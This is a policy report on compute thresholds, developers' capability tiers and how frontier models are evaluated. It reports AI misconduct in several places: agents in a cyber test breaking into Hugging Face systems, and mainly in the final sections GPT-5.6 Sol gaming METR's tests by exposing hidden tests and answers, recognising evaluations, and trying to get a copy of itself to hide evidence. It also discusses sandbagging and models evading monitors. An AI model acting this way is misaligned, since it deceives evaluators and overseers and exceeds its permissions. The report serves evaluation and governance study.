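Larch, the hypothetical model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was only just above California's floor. Even if the compute needed to match it fell by only 3x a year, a competitor could match it from below that floor within about a month. After two years, the compute needed would be slightly above the EU's 10²⁵ floor at 3x a year and well below it at 6x. At 60x, it would be less than the 10²³ FLOP at which the European Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

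The calculation assumes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls at a steady rate, and that it falls as fast for hacking or biological skill as for general benchmark scores. The estimates above do not test the second assumption.

Meanwhile, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5x a year. After two years at that pace, the largest runs use 25 times as much compute, and a fixed floor covers more models that are far behind the frontier. So a floor that nobody revises produces more false alarms and more misses over time.

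*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what would happen if the compute needed to train dangerous models kept falling. Governments would first have to lower the threshold. Later, developers could train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

### Distillation from stronger models

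Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early demonstration of how much compute distillation can save. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would yield a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the EU and California floors. That exact ratio is unlikely to hold for the most advanced models, since DistilBERT was a small model with narrow uses. Casper and colleagues also propose a fuller count that includes the compute used to train a proprietary teacher, which would remove much of the apparent saving.

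Distillation has a limit that favours compute floors, because someone must still train the strong teacher model. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but does not let a developer go beyond them with the same compute.

### More computation at the time of use

Running a trained model is called inference, and a user can often get better results by using more compute for it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In sequential scaling the model reasons for longer before it answers. In parallel scaling it makes many separate attempts, and the user picks the best or takes a majority vote.

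Suppose a model writes a working software attack in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check automatically whether an attack works. If fifty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The user has made an unreliable tool reliable without changing the model's training compute. In practice, a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and without a good way to check answers, the user may not recognise the right one. Returns also diminish. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

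Within those limits, inference can substitute for training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives two examples. Using a technique called recursive self-aggregation, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These benchmark results do not show that a small model could match a large one on a long, difficult attack.

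### Tools and scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory, divides up its work and feeds results back to it. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage.

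*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that many enhancements made after pre-training improve a model as much as a 5x increase in training compute would, and some as much as a 20x increase. Fine-tuning is one of these enhancements, and some laws count the compute it uses toward a model's total. The other enhancements, such as better prompting, add almost no compute to any total.

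Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. These include gains from inference, scaffolding and restricted assets, such as a government's secret file of software flaws. They argue that any rule based on a model's own capability profile works if the developer can find out before release what users will later get the model to do. Predicting this is becoming harder because scaffolds are cheap compared with pre-training, successful designs spread freely, and better base models make more elaborate designs possible.

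They want testers to assess what an attacker with given resources could extract in a given time, and to reassess when new techniques appear. They would also place duties on companies that build unusually capable systems on other people's models. They suggest exploring controls at cloud providers, but admit that the legal and technical obstacles are large.

One objection is that most of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so the base model still determines what is possible. Goemans and colleagues accept that base models matter and want to supplement the existing rules, not replace them. They reply that even if the maximum capability doesn't change, more people can reach dangerous levels of ability as cheaper models improve. This reply is persuasive in the case of a compute floor because the additional people are mostly using models that the floor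 was meant to exempt.

Current law does little about compute used at inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and the emerging British rules, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. California's floor counts only the compute used to train a model and later modify it. The EU's rule on private synthetic data does count some inference, but only inference used to make a model.

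Ansari also rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use. The underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial production. None would be adequate against a skilled state that runs the model itself.

### Hooker's critique and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were a poor way to govern risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case. Data quality, later optimisation and network design all change what a model can do, and its risk also depends on its training data and where people use it. A compute threshold may therefore burden harmless large models, miss capable small ones and encourage developers to manipulate their compute totals. In medicine and aviation, by contrast, regulators choose thresholds with a well-established link to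 harm.

Cohere supports this with cases in which small models beat much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B. The numbers in those names are billions of parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of data, so comparing size alone overstates the difference in compute. The primer's complaint that hardly any existing model would reach the thresholds is also out of date, because the largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the International AI Safety Report. The core of the critique, that the relation between compute and capability is unstable, has held up much better.

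Defenders of compute floors mostly accept that a fixed floor stops matching capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a floor as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with the real assessment to follow. Regulators can know the compute figure before training, when no capability test is possible, and outsiders can in principle verify it afterwards. The cost of large runs also keeps universities and small firms out of scope.

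A fixed compute floor is easiest to defend for the first model to acquire a new ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that advances at the frontier came mainly from training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. New abilities should therefore usually appear first in models well above the floor. But it also found that the compute needed for a given capability varied by up to 61x depending on the developer's own technology. An ability that takes one company 10²⁶ FLOP might take a more efficient company 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

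A fixed compute floor gradually stops catching later models as they reach the same abilities with less compute, but it gives warning. Testers can identify a dangerous ability in a leading model, and others can prepare defences before it spreads. Suppose an ability first took 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of g each year. They then have about two years before it drops below the EU floor of 10²⁵ FLOP if g is 3, or ten months if g is 16.

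### Repairing the floor

Regulators could revise the floor on a schedule, and the EU and California already have procedures for changing it. After a year without revision, the floor is wrong by a factor of g, and after two years by g². Casper and colleagues would update it every three to six months, which keeps the error small but makes planning difficult. If a company has booked chips for a long training run, the floor could drop below the run's total compute halfway through. The law could apply whichever floor was in force when training began, but it would then treat identical models differently depending on their start dates.

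A published formula, such as a law that divides the floor by three every year, would be more predictable, but it would fix one estimate of g in advance. If the true value were 16, the floor would be 28 times too high after two years. Lowering a floor also brings in many more developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts more than 200 models above 10²³ FLOP, compared with two in 2017.

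Cohere recommends thresholds that move with the technology. One version would set the floor relative to the leading models, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would keep the number of covered companies manageable, but a developer's duties would then depend on a competitor's secret figures. The regulator could restore certainty by publishing a number each year, which amounts to a scheduled update. A relative floor suits a law about the newest risks, but it would fail to limit the spread of known ones. With the largest runs growing 5x a year, the floor would rise while the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell, so it would release developers behind the leaders from the rules even sooner than a fixed floor would.

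Combining training and inference compute in one measure is the least practical of these repairs. Adding the inference compute used on one task to the training compute barely changes the total. The model with 100 billion parameters from the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a user has it generate ten million tokens on a single problem, that takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than one four-millionth of the training compute. Adding up every user's inference would mostly measure the model's popularity. A useful measure would have to give extra weight to the inference spent on each task, and nobody has established what that weight should be. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers rarely publish the necessary data and that the relation between inference and capability is less well understood. This repair would also create the most legal uncertainty, because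 a customer who ran the model for longer could push it over the floor after release.

Compute floors for particular fields are easier to apply. Executive Order 14110 set a floor of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general floor. Developers still know in advance whether a model is above the floor that applies to it, except when there is a dispute over whether its training data is mainly biological sequences.

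The Commission can designate equally capable models below the floor, so it can cover distilled models and later, more efficiently trained models that would fall outside any compute threshold. As a result, a developer below the floor cannot be sure from its compute figures alone that the strict duties will never apply. A fixed floor with dated revisions and a designation power limits that uncertainty to developers of unusually capable models, while a relative floor or a combined measure would extend it to every developer near the threshold.

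## How developers define capability tiers

Most leading developers set out their capability thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that ranks dangerous abilities in levels and sets safeguards for each. Each company writes its own framework, so the same model could be at the second-highest level in one and below the lowest level in another, even though the levels have similar names.

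### The main frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

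In biology, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must secure such a model during development and have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard before release. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

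The self-improvement levels concern the speed of AI research. A High model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. A Critical model can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise from either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. A model at the High level requires tighter security but no limits on release.

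Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, writes scenarios that could lead to each one, and rates a model by how much it contributes to those scenarios. A model is rated high if releasing it could substantially contribute to any scenario, and critical if continued development alone could do so. It is also critical if its release would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. All other models are rated moderate or lower. Meta may release a high or critical model only once tested safeguards bring its risk down to moderate, and it may keep developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

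Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automated AI research and cyber operations. A model reached the CBRN-3 level if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. It reached CBRN-4 if it could give substantial uplift to a moderately resourced state programme. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than without it. Each level required stronger protection of the model's weights and stronger safeguards on its use. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 and now has levels called CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-2 covering novel weapons.

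Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared in December 2025, covers CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 when it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind must then apply mitigations, and its policy includes conditions for stopping both release and development.

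xAI groups its risks into malicious use and loss of control. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it relies much more than most companies on numerical benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", but xAI describes its thresholds only as ones it "may utilize". METR found conditions for halting development in the policies of the other four companies but not in xAI's.

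The table compares the biological and cyber levels. The entries for Anthropic come from version 2.2.

| Company and level | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps novices create known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
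| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Covered as a risk area |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially uplifts a moderately resourced state programme | Covered as a risk area |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Adds expected harm at severe scale by helping actors with low to medium resources | Covered as a risk area |
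| Meta, high | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario, such as a small, unskilled group completing complex laboratory work | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario, such as finding flaws that take experts a month or more |
| Meta, critical | Development alone could contribute, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | As for biology |

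### Working backwards from a harm

Meta explains most clearly how a developer uses a harm to define a level. One of its cyber outcomes is mass casualties or significant financial loss from attacks on previously unknown flaws in popular software. In the corresponding scenario, an attacker uses AI to find and exploit flaws that would take a team of human experts an average of at least a month per flaw, and does so far more cheaply or quickly than is possible without frontier AI.

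Expert time limits the attacker. A team that takes a month to find each flaw finds about twelve a year. If a model could do the same work in a day, the attacker could find about thirty times as many. The test should therefore measure how reliably a model can find and exploit flaws in large, real programs. If a model can do this well enough to contribute substantially to the scenario, it is high-risk, and Meta must have working safeguards before releasing it.

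The reasoning identifies the right ability but not how much of it is too much. A model might cut the month to three weeks, which helps the attacker a little, or to a day, which removes the obstacle. Meta gives no number for "substantially". Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating.

OpenAI's biological threshold has a similar structure. The harm is terrorism by non-state groups using known agents, and the obstacle is a lack of expertise. OpenAI divides making a weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It tests whether a model supplies the critical and sensitive information that each stage requires, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI rates a model High if it gets novices past these difficulties. It starts preparing safeguards when a model seems likely to reach a level, before any formal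 finding, so that it does not end up with a finished model and no safeguards.

Developers choose which harms to cover before they define levels. Meta considers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI uses similar criteria, partly borrowed from Meta, and adds that the relevant ability must be measurable. It excludes political persuasion from its framework on these grounds and handles it through usage rules. It has also moved nuclear weapons to a secondary research list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. Google DeepMind keeps harmful manipulation in its framework, and Meta includes large-scale scams under cybersecurity. A company may therefore omit a harm from its levels because it handles that harm elsewhere or cannot yet measure it.

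### Similar names, different tests

Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, has four CBRN levels: low, medium, high and critical. Microsoft's high level is not equivalent to OpenAI's High level despite the similar name, as two hypothetical models show.

The first model gives biologists with doctorates meaningful help in developing and delivering a new, moderately dangerous threat, but doesn't help beginners. Microsoft would rate it high, because uplift to an expert working on a novel threat is enough for that rating. It would reach neither of OpenAI's levels, because High requires help to novices and Critical requires a "highly dangerous" novel threat or a fully automated process.

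The second model helps a science graduate make a known agent but not spread it. OpenAI would rate it High because the company's definition requires only that the novice can create the threat. Read literally, Microsoft's definition and Anthropic's CBRN-3 would not apply, because Microsoft's covers both developing and delivering a weapon, and CBRN-3 covered both creating or obtaining one and deploying it.

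The schemes also differ on whether safeguards affect the rating. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because it assumes a determined attacker will get round refusals. Meta also rates models before applying safeguards, except that it rates a model whose release would uniquely enable a scenario as critical only if it cannot reduce the risk. Microsoft rates a model as low if it does not respond to questions about CBRN attacks. A very capable model that refused every such question would fit that description, even though someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals.

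Companies also differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI, and Meta's cyber scenarios use what is feasible without frontier AI. These baselines leave out competitors' current models, so an ability that counts as dangerous today will still count once every company's models have it. A threshold based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, would restrict the first company to reach an ability much more than the second.

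OpenAI considers other companies' models later in the process, when its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether safeguards are good enough. The group takes into account the risk that those companies' comparable models already create. Two models rated High but released a year apart could therefore need different safeguards.

### Classifying a model without proof

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without establishing that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months later, describes this practice, in which the company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence.

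If a model fails simplified versions of a dangerous task, it probably cannot do the real one, but success does not prove that it can. OpenAI therefore uses some tests only to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If a model does well on them, its status remains uncertain until experts examine it further.

Precautionary classification gives a developer a good reason to test well, because when uncertainty leads to restrictions, better evidence can free a harmless model from them. If a model instead counted as safe until someone showed otherwise, the developer could avoid safeguards by testing less thoroughly.

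But precaution also has drawbacks. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to run the difficult tests that would determine what the model can do. The public then learns only that the model is "treated as High", which could describe anything from a model that falls just short of the threshold to one that is seriously dangerous. The company can also still decide that a weak test was enough to rule the threshold out, and this becomes more tempting as the consequences of reaching the threshold get worse for the company. For OpenAI, treating a model as High means adding protections it may already have built for an earlier model, while treating one as Critical could mean stopping development.

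OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI continued some work on the model. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company required its strictest security for Astra workloads and monitored all use of the model with tools. Some training and testing met the new requirements, and much of the rest remained paused. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

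On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer. OpenAI said in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber functions. The safeguards had to stop attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model took by itself. The second requirement also applied during development.

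OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that pause followed a separate incident in which agents in one of its cyber tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The halt rule for Critical models never produced a complete stop, because the rule stops applying once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI judged that it had done so by the time it made the formal finding.

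The 2025 framework contains no standard for the Critical level, only a statement that OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached it. In August 2026 OpenAI still described a revision as future work. Its *Safety* news page lists no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November. The safeguards for OpenAI's first Critical model therefore appear to rest on blog posts and internal requirements that the company wrote while preparing the model for release.

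Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1, which covers known weapons, but not CB-2, which covers novel ones. The model therefore needs the CB-1 protections, and whether the next model will reach CB-2 remains open. A company with only one biological level would have to either restrict such a model as if it could help design new weapons or leave it without the protections for known ones.

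### Tiers required by the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though developers may add estimates of risk or of how a model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. California's SB 53 is looser, because it requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose whether to have several tiers.

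OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May 2026, explaining that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and that the new framework applied parts of it to legal duties. The new framework has three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control. In cyber and CBRN, Tier 2 largely repeats the wording of High, and Tier 3 that of Critical. Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond public information, or only modest technical help.

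The tiers for loss of control combine a model's skill with its ability to escape supervision. A Tier 1 model behaves deceptively only in narrow tests where someone prompts it to. A Tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

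OpenAI's two documents suggest that its capability levels may not follow closely from the harms it wants to prevent. The governance framework covers harms starting at roughly California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least a hundred, yet both documents describe dangerous biological capability in the same way. If OpenAI had derived the capability levels separately from each harm threshold, those in the governance framework would probably be lower. A model that could help someone kill a hundred people might well fall below the capability levels in both documents, even though the governance framework covers harm on that scale.

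Astra meets the definition of Critical in cyber, which is almost the same as the definition of Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the May 2026 document. Measure 4.1 requires a tier that Astra has not reached, so OpenAI would have to add a fourth. The requirement is useful because it stops a developer from treating its top tier as final. But it also means that a company has to describe abilities more dangerous than those it has just restricted, when it has little experience of them.

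Harmful manipulation fits the scheme least well. OpenAI identifies it as a systemic risk but gives no tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release addresses influence campaigns better than testing a model beforehand. The argument is reasonable, because the harm from such campaigns depends heavily on how many accounts take part and whom they reach. But the lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with a measure that calls for them for each identified risk.

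### What a company can change by itself

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking one can also break the law. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it. At OpenAI, for example, no outside body has to agree to changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Senior staff can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

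Meta's revision keeps the same headings but weakens the promise for the worst cases, while covering more models and more kinds of risk. In the first version, which METR quotes, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the risk could not be mitigated. In the second version, the corresponding measure is called "Develop with Mitigations". Meta also limits its security commitment for critical models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification that does not appear in the commitment for high-risk models. The first version's thresholds depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario. The second version's mostly depend on whether it could substantially contribute to one, a test that more models should meet. Meta has also added loss of control to the risks it covers.

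Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It changed this commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, under which, Semafor reported that month, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Supporters of this condition can argue that if one careful company stops while others continue, less careful companies will lead AI development. But competition is closest when a pause would set a company back most, so the commitment no longer applies when it would have mattered most. In December 2025, METR counted eight company policies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's and Meta's.

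Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has said that the company may lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. The change does not affect the capability level assigned to OpenAI's model.

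The clause is based on marginal risk. If attackers can already use an unprotected model, strict limits on an equally capable one prevent little harm and inconvenience legitimate users. But suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of harmful requests and a competitor's block 40%. OpenAI could reduce its figure to 50% and still be more protective than the competitor. Each company with such a clause could correctly conclude that its own change added little risk, yet attackers would end up with several poorly protected models instead of one, and could switch to another if any company fixed its safeguards or closed their accounts.

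How much the clause could weaken protection also depends on how strong the original requirement was. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the sections on safeguards mostly gave no level of assurance. It concluded that the document was not much of a commitment. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership makes the final decision on whether they do. The company could therefore accept weaker protection without invoking the competitor clause, by judging that weaker safeguards were sufficient.

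## How a model is tested against a capability threshold

A capability tier has no effect until someone decides that a model has reached it, and the Frontier Model Forum says how to decide this is still an open question. The tiers are defined by what a model could help people do in the world, which nobody can measure directly. Testers instead choose tasks that stand for the threat, get the model to do them as well as it can, score its attempts, and compare the result with a human baseline or a cut-off. They then judge whether the model has the ability that the threshold describes. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

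### Choosing tasks that stand for the threat

The tests that are easiest to repeat on every new model usually resemble the threat least. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or problems that a program can mark. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what it gives them. Uplift trials are slower still, because they compare people who do a task with the model against people who do it without. Anthropic used all three methods to assess the biological risks of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, and ran separate automated tests for known and novel weapons.

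Evaluators usually test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs a large set of these. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

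AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

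The simulation is more realistic than a single challenge but easier than most real targets. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access, and that the test cannot show whether it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's High level for cyber covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so even if a model finished The Last Ones every time, the result would not establish whether it is High.

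Failures can be just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents the control systems of an industrial site. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

### Drawing out the best performance

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. When elicitation falls short, testers mistake a limit of their method for a limit of the model. Seven of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include an intention to avoid underestimating a model this way.

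Safeguards are the most obvious obstacle. On cyber tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. In the same document, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing working attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also gives the scores of three other models with their safeguards on. Such scores show customers what they will get, but a test against a threshold needs a version that rarely refuses. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for the evaluation that METR (2026) published in June.

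The result also depends on the computing budget. AISI allowed each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. For its shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so it can compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this lower limit understates what current models can do. That is acceptable for measuring progress, but a test against a threshold needs the higher limit.

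A third source of error is the harness, the program that connects a model to a test, presents each task and controls what the model can remember. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much a harness can change a score. The games do not test for anything dangerous, but the same problem can arise in any long task. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

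| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a policy had set a cut-off of 80%, Astra would have been below it in every row of one column and above it in every row of the other. The best Provider Adapter result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard harness result.

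OpenAI had already described the effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on the same two features. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and deleting its oldest messages, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

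ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions. For a threshold, the higher score is more relevant, because an attacker can use whatever settings work best. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many articles, including TNW's own, made the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

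Testers cannot try everything that users will try later. Goemans and colleagues propose testing for what an attacker with given resources could extract, as described above, but they doubt that even this would let developers foresee every result. They cite evidence that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would. For a model with open weights, testers also have to consider what others could do by retraining it.

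### Scoring attempts when the model cheats

METR uses a "time horizon", the length of task that a model would complete half the time, to measure how well models work without help. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the time horizon from how consistently the model finishes each one. The calculation requires a clear decision about whether each attempt succeeded.

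GPT-5.6 Sol made that decision difficult. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calls this cheating, which it defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The estimate depends almost entirely on how those attempts are counted.

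| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

There is no clearly correct way to score attempts in which a model cheated. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could make the estimate too low. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a flaw in a test environment is a skill that matters for hacking. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

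METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence, but METR did not produce the benchmark scores. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be responsible for some of the cheating.

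### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use, which can make it look safer than it is. It could deliberately do badly on a test of ability, leaving a dangerous skill undetected. It could also follow rules during a test of conduct that it would otherwise break.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but METR did not measure how much this changed the results. The model cheated fairly openly, which gave METR some reassurance, because if OpenAI and METR could detect these faults, they would probably detect worse ones too. By the same reasoning, a much better-behaved successor could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself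 to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

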